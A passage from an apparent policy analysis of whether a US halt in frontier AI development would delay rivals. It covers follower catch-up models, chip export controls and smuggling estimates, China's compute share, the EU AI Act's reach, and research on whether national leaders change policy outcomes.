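None of these studies measures how fast followers would advance on their own, because the leader was still advancing in all of them. Two developers could each be three months behind the American laboratories, one doing its own research and the other copying each new American method. If the American laboratories stopped, the first would continue at the same pace and catch up in three months, while the second would slow down.

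Public scores also leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American company finished its best model two months before releasing it, the real lead is two months longer. That adds two months of delay if rivals keep their pace, or four if they halve it. But Chinese companies may be holding models back too, so the real lead could be longer or shorter than the measured one.

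### Whether rivals could keep up alone

The most important reply to the sceptics is that rivals may depend on the leading country, and so might not continue at their old speed if it slowed down. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI without a treaty, points out that people who fear China would overtake a slower America often also say that Chinese developers depend on copying American models. If they are that dependent, slowing American models might slow everyone. The essay calls this speculation and says it would be good to know how much of each foreign release derives from American capabilities.

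Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Poorer developers can narrow such a gap by reproducing the leader's methods. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Several developers also released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

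They can also train on answers from a stronger model, usually called distillation. Epoch AI's essay gives weak evidence that this lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text, from Anthropic's Claude. If the leader stopped improving, its rivals would gradually run out of new methods to copy and better answers to train on.

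Without American research to copy, Chinese laboratories would still have their own researchers. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if copying were enough. Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models a follower that advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's knowledge, which closes a share of the gap each month. When the leader stops, the gap narrows and there is less left to absorb, so the follower slows as it approaches. In the main example, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and takes 12 months to catch up. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had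 as much compute as the leader.

Once the follower in the main example catches up with the leader, it has nobody to learn from, and its research runs at about 13% of the speed the leader could manage. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader would take 18 months to get from start to finish. If the leader stopped permanently at the start, Gan's equations imply that the follower would finish after about 48 months. The delay would be 30 months, the same as if the follower averaged half the leader's pace.

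Gan worked backwards to the 81% from a 12-month catch-up time, which was a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result is not fully independent of that group's views. In a simpler version of the model, the share rises to 94% if the assumed lead is four months instead of six, and falls to 58% if it is eight. The model explains why dependence would make a halt more effective, but it cannot establish how dependent Chinese developers are.

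Export controls on chips could slow rivals further, to the extent that they work. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that it can therefore keep its lead while running research below full speed and continuing to deploy AI. Epoch AI's essay also argues that the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less certain about the longer run, when China may make many more chips of its own. On that view, a president who waits may gain less time from a halt.

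### Whether others would stop too

A halt might also persuade rivals to stop, which would undermine the claim that they would carry on regardless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard deciding whether to pursue superintelligence. As in the simpler game between Washington and Beijing, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning is worth less. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither side can be sure there is anything to win, whereas confidence that it is possible can make the laggard desperate and the frontrunner bold.

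On a Saturday morning in September, Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). But agreeing in public is easy. On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that carries no penalties and does not address the speed of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, finds that rivals' responses depend on how the rewards are structured and "need not reinforce restraint".

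Beijing might not see an American slowdown as an invitation to slow down too. The Chinese experts in Qi's article thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Beijing would find an actual American halt harder to dismiss as containment than a speech about one, particularly if the halt came with inspections of American data centres.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, raises a different doubt about the race, saying that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to work in factories, hospitals and government rather than build artificial general intelligence, or AI with a broad range of human abilities. If so, China could keep improving useful products while moving more slowly towards the most dangerous capabilities. This is only partly reassuring, because Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government, and a system built for ordinary research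 could turn out to be dangerous.

### What a few months are worth

Even if the sceptics are right about the rivals and a halt gains only three months, it might still be worth having. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic said in July that they had stopped some development because of safety concerns and resumed it after adding safeguards. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate lowers the risk at every later level of capability by about 64%. The same formula gives a reduction of about 23% for three months.

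That benefit depends on who builds the dangerous system and whether they use the research. In Gan's grim scenario, a leader with no rival and no restraint has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. With a rival racing as well, the risk is 80%, but it falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research. These results assume that the first country to finish can prevent a disaster in the other. Without that assumption, the pause only reduces the risk from 99% to 94%. If the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the pause instead reduces the risk from 94% to 47%. A president who halts development would therefore have good reason to give the resulting safety research away.

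Some kinds of slowdown could do harm, which is a point in the sceptics' favour. One of the rules Gan tests slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. This lowers the risk from the leader's own systems but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when a careless rival can catch up at a very dangerous stage.

A delay also gives institutions time to catch up. The atomic agency's statute took effect about 43 months after Eisenhower's speech. In the earlier example, rivals at full speed would reach the dangerous capability 27 months after a halt, too soon for an agency built at that pace. At half speed they would take 54 months, which would leave enough time. Governments could also start before an emergency, which would weaken the argument that institutions are too slow. IFP, an American innovation policy think tank, recommends using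 the existing US–China dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research.

### Winning instead of slowing

Some people accept that rivals will keep developing advanced AI and conclude that their own country should build it first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted by Lawfare, called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race", as America had won the space race. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was to avoid wasting the advantage they already had. It fears that authoritarian governments would otherwise write the rules and use the best models for repression on a huge scale, a concern that people who want a halt need to answer.

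Racing and slowing are partly compatible, because a bigger lead leaves more room to stop later. But even if a halt would fail, trying to win makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds and if winning protects it from whatever others build afterwards. According to the Lawfare article, AI probably has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon, and weapons developed in one country have historically spread quickly to others able to make them.

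Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why anyone should assume that it would still control an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant. By Gan's numbers, the leader's own systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in a full-speed race, even if the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere.

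Someone who thinks the starting risk is much lower than the 75% in Gan's model, or who mainly fears what a hostile government would do with AI, could still reasonably prefer to race. With a starting risk of 25%, a race in the model carries a 28% chance of catastrophe. Someone who mainly fears loss of control gains little from racing, because the outcome is about as bad whichever country loses control first.

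### Countries with no frontier developer

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index has been American, so a ban in a country such as Norway or Kenya would remove almost no frontier work. The formula for the delay applies only when the leading country stops. If American developers carry on, the dangerous capability still arrives in 24 months, and the delay is zero however slowly others move. A halt by China alone would also produce no delay, though it could cut off the supply of the best new open-weight models.

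Britain is unusual because a ban there would interrupt some frontier research, at Google DeepMind. But Google could offer the researchers jobs in California, where they would have the same employer and use the same data centres, so the research would probably be easier to relocate than in almost any other case.

A ban in a country without a frontier developer could become useful if Washington ordered a halt, because companies looking to work elsewhere would have one fewer country open to them. Twenty such bans would not delay anything today, but they could help keep the follower pace down after an American halt. Until then, a country like Norway can affect frontier research only through things that foreign developers want from it, such as customers, electricity or equipment.

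## How far export controls and market rules reach abroad

A government can pressure foreign developers by withholding equipment they need or by setting conditions for selling in its market. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The European Union sets conditions for sale through its AI Act. Both policies have changed how foreign companies behave, but it is much harder to show that either has slowed the research that could lead to a catastrophe.

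### How the chip controls work

Regulators first score a chip's speed by multiplying the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, scored just under 2,400. A second test takes account of the chip's area, so that manufacturers cannot avoid the rule by selling the same technology as smaller chips.

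Officials refuse chip export licences for China by default unless an exception applies, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. The Commerce Department confirmed in guidance on 31 May that sellers also need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

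Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss them. The United States deals with this through the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to some goods made abroad. A Taiwanese seller has to answer three questions:

1. Is the chip powerful enough to count as a controlled item?
2. Did the manufacturer use controlled American technology or software, or a factory whose major equipment came from such technology?
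3. Is the chip going to a restricted country, or to a company with its headquarters or parent there?

If all three answers are yes, the seller needs an American licence, even if no American handles the chip. The second answer is almost always yes, because every leading chip factory uses American machines and design software. A manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk penalties and the loss of its American suppliers. In December 2024 Washington applied the same method to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Since then, Samsung and SK Hynix have needed an American licence to sell it to China, although they make most of it in South Korea.

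In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to go further with its "AI diffusion" rule, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but not open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule would have applied to some weights produced abroad, if the developer had used advanced chips made with American technology. A company that trained a model in Asia could have needed Washington's permission to send it to a third country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

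### Why Dutch and Japanese machines matter

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, but it needs machines that can print extremely small circuits. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the previous generation uses light of 193 nanometres. A factory can still print fine circuits with the older machines by exposing each layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects.

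The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In 2023 it also began to require licences for the better machines of the previous generation, and Japan restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. Without those decisions, the American controls would have had a large gap. A Chinese factory cut off from an American supplier such as Applied Materials could have bought some of the same kinds of equipment from Japan's Tokyo Electron, and no American company makes a substitute for ASML's machines.

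These restrictions seem to have had a lasting effect. Epoch AI expects SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to remain unable to print circuits denser than 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that China would also have produced far more high-bandwidth memory with access to the best tools.

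China still buys a lot of less advanced equipment. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that China provided 29.1% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's in its 2025 financial year. The three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China. A Dutch or Japanese prime minister therefore has real power over Chinese chipmaking, but using all of it would cause large losses at home.

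### Four years of tightening and relaxation

The first version of the controls was easy to avoid. It restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold nearly the same processors under the names A800 and H800. The Commerce Department closed that loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the much slower H20.

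ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips Nvidia sold legally in each period. It converts them into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic.

| Period | Nvidia chips sold legally in China | Approximate number | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
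| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

Chinese customers bought more computing power in the first year of the controls than in the two years before. This measure understates the value of the H20 chip, which has fast memory and is better suited to running models than to training them.

The Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and relented in July, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. On 8 December 2025 Washington announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip it had ever approved for China. The H200 can do as much arithmetic as the H100 and has more memory. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to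 China after Huang's exit* (2026).

US permission to export chips did not guarantee sales. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had produced about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped making them to wait for Chinese import approvals. Sales reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that Nvidia reported on 17 November, or about 80,000 chips at a price of perhaps $30,000 each. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, announced the same day that the company had stopped shipping them.

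The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a 132-page rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries. Data-centre operators now need licences to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The department skipped the usual public comment period, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

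American export law affects countries other than the United States and China. Singapore signed the September call for control of frontier models, but its data centres now need permission from the US government to buy AI chips.

### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to about 15%, largely because researchers count different things. ChinaTalk, which uses one of the broadest counts, includes both chips inside China and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

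| Source of compute | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented compute abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but the first writer is confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

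Leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so ChinaTalk's total comes to about 14% of that. Without rented compute, it falls to 9%, close to the roughly 10% in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production records to trace where chips have gone since 2022. If smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers are left out too, the share is about 6%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* makes a similarly narrow count and finds just over 5% at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. These estimates mostly agree once they cover the same chips. (They are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk uses some of Epoch AI's data.)

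#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling through the end of 2025 in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lower that figure to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raise it to allow for undiscovered schemes. They guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the total but consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each handles.

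The first method gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That combined figure would be about a third of the compute inside China.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the chips in the first count. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts have not decided most of the allegations, so the estimate could change considerably if one of the large cases proved unfounded.

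Trade records provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and that they could have provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year.

#### Rented compute

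Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent an Nvidia chip in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. ChinaTalk thinks such rentals gave Chinese companies more compute than any other source, and singles out a cluster that Oracle built in Johor, Malaysia, for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. But nobody outside the cloud companies knows the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and the upper figure would be nearly half of all the compute sold.

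The November rule should help, because sellers and data-centre operators must now investigate who owns their customers. The rule is too recent for anyone to measure its effect.

#### Chinese chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the combined computing power of Huawei's chips will equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, that share reaches only 6%.

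Huawei's main shortage is memory. It has relied on Samsung memory it stockpiled before the December 2024 restrictions and some smuggled memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers made, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

The consulting firm Futurum is more optimistic about China's prospects, arguing in *Escape Velocity* that Chinese high-bandwidth memory is one generation behind, whereas Epoch AI puts the gap at two generations. But even if Huawei solved its memory problem, it would still need better processors, which SMIC would have to make without the best lithography machines.

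### What this implies about China's pace

Chinese developers have said for years that they need more chips. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said his company's problem was export bans on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI had a large research budget, while serving customers took up most of his own company's compute. These complaints fit the independent estimates. Developers can use a shortage to excuse weak results or seek government help, but it would be odd for a company with plenty of chips to tell its investors and customers that it was short of them.

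The shortage probably leaves Chinese laboratories with fewer experiments, smaller training runs or slower service. They have also struggled to replace Nvidia's chips. By 2025, only two of the notable models that Chinese developers had built without foreign partners had been trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty partly to Chinese chips' unstable and poorly documented software.

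However, the gap between models is much smaller than the gap in compute. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, a ratio of 7.2 to 1. The computing power of chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If both countries' stocks grew at that rate, China would reach any given American total after

log 7.2 / log 2.5 ≈ 2.2 years.

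Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average. Chinese developers have evidently made up for most of their disadvantage in compute through means such as efficient training methods, rented chips and learning from American models. A president therefore could not count on a sevenfold advantage in compute to provide two years of safety.

A country's compute can also grow quickly while its share of the world total stays small. If the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold each year, a country that keeps 10% of it will have about six times as much compute after two years. If a dangerous model requires a certain amount of compute, export controls that limit China to a small share delay Chinese developers in reaching that amount but do not prevent them from reaching it.

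Comparing China's progress before and after October 2022 cannot show how much difference the controls made. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and investment in AI surged in both the United States and China. Developers also stockpiled chips, Washington repeatedly changed the rules, and Beijing restricted imports itself. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek or Alibaba would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips. Without the controls, the seven-month lag might have been two months, or it might have been about the same if the shortage pushed engineers to find more efficient methods.

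The time an American halt gains depends on how much rivals slow down. In the earlier delay formula, with the danger 24 months away and rivals seven months behind, a halt gains about 10 months if rivals keep 90% of their pace and about 28 months if they keep 60%. The evidence on chips suggests that controls slow rivals, but it cannot establish which of those estimates is closer to the truth.

Export controls would probably matter more during a halt than they do now. American laboratories would stop buying chips for frontier training, and Nvidia would want to sell those chips elsewhere. Without the controls, Chinese companies could buy many of them and speed up. A president planning a halt would therefore have good reason to keep the controls and to ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep theirs.

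### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

The main objection to the controls is that they give China a reason to stop depending on American technology. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* reports that he described China as "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. The general worry is reasonable, given that the American satellite industry declined after the export controls of the 1990s.

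Chinese companies seem to have responded this way. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he is leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the semiconductor industry by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, partly because Nvidia cannot sell its best chips in China. The revenue helps Huawei develop better ones.

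But China wanted its own chip industry long before the American export controls of 2022. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, when Chinese companies could buy almost any American chip. When Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell China its H20 and then its H200 chips, Beijing held up purchases of both. If Chinese leaders limit imports of the chips they are allowed to buy, selling more of them will not necessarily keep the country dependent on American suppliers.

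The objection applies better to controls on chips than to controls on chipmaking machines. A chip ban creates demand for Chinese substitutes, while restrictions on machines make those substitutes harder to produce. Satellite customers in the 1990s could turn to European manufacturers, but only ASML sells extreme ultraviolet machines. In 2026, Huawei has huge demand for its chips but still produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, which suggests that the machine controls have so far had the larger effect.

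Foreign leaders will permanently lose most of this influence if Chinese companies develop their own advanced lithography machines, which could happen in the 2030s. Epoch AI expects them to succeed eventually, though probably not before 2030. The loss would matter much more if dangerous AI is 20 years away than if it arrives within a few years.

### Whether controls damage trust

Controls can also make cooperation harder. In April 2025, China responded to American restrictions by requiring licences to export several rare-earth materials, and the shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe. Ganglani recounts that the two governments suspended some of their restrictions that autumn under a truce that runs until 10 January 2027. The day after Washington issued the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction".

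The leaders still met two days later. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes them holding hands and briefly hugging. They had agreed to set up their AI incident channel in September while the chip controls remained in force, so the controls have not prevented modest agreements on safety. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) nevertheless thought the new restrictions could strain the improved relationship.

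A deal to limit frontier training would need much more trust. China might see American demands for information about its chips as preparation for the next round of restrictions. Washington could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections, but its many reversals since 2022 give Chinese leaders reason to doubt that it would keep such an agreement.

### The EU AI Act and foreign companies

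The European Union's influence over foreign AI companies comes mainly from its market of about 450 million people, not from a hardware monopoly like Nvidia's. Its AI Act applies to any company that places an AI model on the EU market, even if its offices and data centres are in California. A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must usually appoint a representative in the EU. The Act can also apply to a foreign AI system whose output people use in the EU.

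Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 probably needed. Providers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

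The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The best-known delay would affect duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, which were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028 at the latest. The proposal did not change the starting dates for the frontier-model duties.

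#### How companies have responded

The Brussels effect can work through companies that follow European rules everywhere or, as CeSIA adds, through other governments that copy those rules. The first route is plausible for frontier models because training a separate European version would be expensive. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties on general-purpose models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But the companies that signed had already published their own safety frameworks, so it is hard to know how much the code changed their practices.

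The clearest cases of companies changing or withholding products mostly involve privacy law:

- In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.
- Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns.
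- In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its coming open-weight models that could process images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. It released them that September under a licence that excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.
- In August 2024 X agreed in an Irish court to stop using certain public posts by Europeans to train its Grok model.

These cases show that European regulators can change American companies' products, sometimes within weeks. The X case also affected training data. But none of the companies appears to have abandoned a frontier model because of European rules. Meta still built the models it withheld from Europe, and people elsewhere could download them.

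#### Selling and researching

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Its preamble also excludes some models that a developer uses only internally. A company could therefore train a dangerous model in California, use it there to design a more capable successor, and have few or no duties under the Act as long as it kept both models out of Europe. Like the American steps on model releases in 2026, the Act offers little protection against an accident before release.

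Market rules can influence research abroad as well as the products sold. A company that plans to sell a model in the EU, for example, may have to assess the model's risks while training it. Legislators could go much further and refuse a foreign company's products unless it let inspectors examine all of its frontier research, including models it never intended to sell.

Even such a strict law would have limited reach, because a company can leave the market. If Europe provided a fifth of a developer's revenue, the developer would rationally leave rather than accept a rule that cost it half its revenue elsewhere. It would be even less willing to comply if it thought superintelligence would soon be worth more than all its current business. Several large markets with the same rule would be harder to abandon, which is the best argument for leaders to coordinate.

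A laboratory can avoid market rules by not selling its products where the rules apply, but it cannot get around export controls on chips that way. Export controls also affect research more directly, though at present they restrict the rivals of American developers and leave the American developers free to continue. The table compares the main instruments that affect developers and industries in other countries.

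| Lever | Who holds it | What it reaches abroad | What evades it | How quickly it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls | The US president | Advanced chips made anywhere with American technology | Smuggling, redesigned chips and Chinese substitutes | Sales can stop within days; effects on new models may take a year or more |
| Limits on rented compute | The US president | Foreign data centres that use American chips | Hidden owners and rentals too small to need a licence | About three months for existing business |
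| Controls on chipmaking machines | The Dutch, Japanese and American governments, mainly by acting together | Chinese chip factories | Machines already in place and repeated exposures with older ones | Several years |
| Restrictions on foreign access to a model | The US president | Foreign users of American models | Comparable models from other developers, including open-weight ones | Hours |
| Rare-earth export licences | China's party leader | Chip and car factories abroad | Stockpiles and other suppliers | Weeks to months |
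| EU AI Act | The European Commission enforces it; member governments and the European Parliament can change it | Models that foreign companies offer in the EU | Leaving the market or keeping a model for internal research | Months to enforce, years to change |

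## Whether the person in office changes policy

Export controls, market rules and treaties all need a leader who wants to use them. People who hope to elect such a leader, or to persuade the current one, assume that a different person, or the same person with different beliefs, would make different policy. This is hard to test, because countries tend to change leaders when other things are changing too. If voters remove a prime minister during a recession and the economy then recovers, the new prime minister may have had nothing to do with it.

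### What happens when leaders die

Economists have partly avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) covers the leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Jones and Olken found 77 such deaths and could use 57 of them to measure a change in economic growth.

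For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders made no difference, these changes should have been about as large as the country's ordinary ups and downs. In fact, their variance was 31% higher. The size of the leader effect follows from a short formula:

leader effect = *σ* × √((*J* − 1)/*T*)

Here *σ* is the usual variation in annual growth, about 6 percentage points, *J* is the ratio of actual to expected variance, 1.312, and *T* is five years. By this formula, replacing an average leader with one who is a standard deviation better adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over a decade, that would make the economy about 16% larger.

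The effect came from autocracies. It was 2.1 percentage points for the 29 autocrats, and strongest where there were no political parties. China's economy, for example, grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after his death. Jones and Olken detected no effect for the 22 democratic leaders. When they looked for changes in particular policies, they found that inflation shifted after autocrats died, but found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict.

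Jones and Olken's second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2007, published in a journal in 2009), compared countries whose leaders survived assassination attempts with countries whose leaders were killed. The comparison is fair if luck decides whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, for example, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying. The study counted 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875. Assassins fired the gun or set off the bomb in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died.

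Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, and later leaders were 19 points more likely to take office by lawful means. Killing a democratic leader changed neither likelihood. The results on war were weaker. Assassinations seemed to intensify small conflicts and perhaps to shorten large ones, but the leader's death had no detectable effect on whether a new war began.

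### How well these findings hold up

An unexpected death can disrupt a government no matter who takes over, and 57 deaths is a small sample. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, therefore used every leader they could, with growth data from 1876 to 2010. They measured how well the identity of the leader explained growth in each country, then shuffled the order of the leaders and measured it again. The real order explained growth better than 997 of 1,000 shuffled orders. As before, the estimated effect was about 1.5 points for a leader one standard deviation above average, with little sign of an effect in countries that had always been democracies.

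Even if leaders are known to matter, it is hard to tell which ones do. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions to economic growth of 650 leaders who had served at least three years. They could distinguish only about 45 from zero, and autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among them. Average growth during a leader's term was nearly useless as a measure of the leader's own contribution. Someone choosing a head of government for their effect on a rare catastrophe would have far less data than economists have on growth.

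The lack of an effect in democracies doesn't settle the matter for the United States and Britain, because when a democratic leader dies, the successor usually comes from the same party. Harold Holt, Australia's prime minister, drowned in 1967, and his fellow Liberal John Gorton took over within weeks. If the quality of successive leaders had a correlation of 0.8, a real effect of 1.5 points would raise the variance by only about 6%, compared with 31% if there were no correlation, and 22 deaths are too few to detect so small an increase. An election can bring a much bigger change, because it can replace a leader with a determined opponent.

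Economic growth is also a demanding test of a president's influence, because it depends on central banks, companies and the weather too. A president can change the rules for releasing an AI model with a single signature. Berry and Fowler found that influence also varied by outcome among American governors, who had no detectable effect on income or employment but accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in property crime and about the same share of the variation in federal aid. Differences between Democrats and Republicans explained almost none of these effects. War is also a poor guide, because it is rare and usually takes two governments. The studies make it hard to believe that leaders are interchangeable, but they provide little evidence about how much one leader could change technology policy in a democracy.

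### Bargaining at two tables

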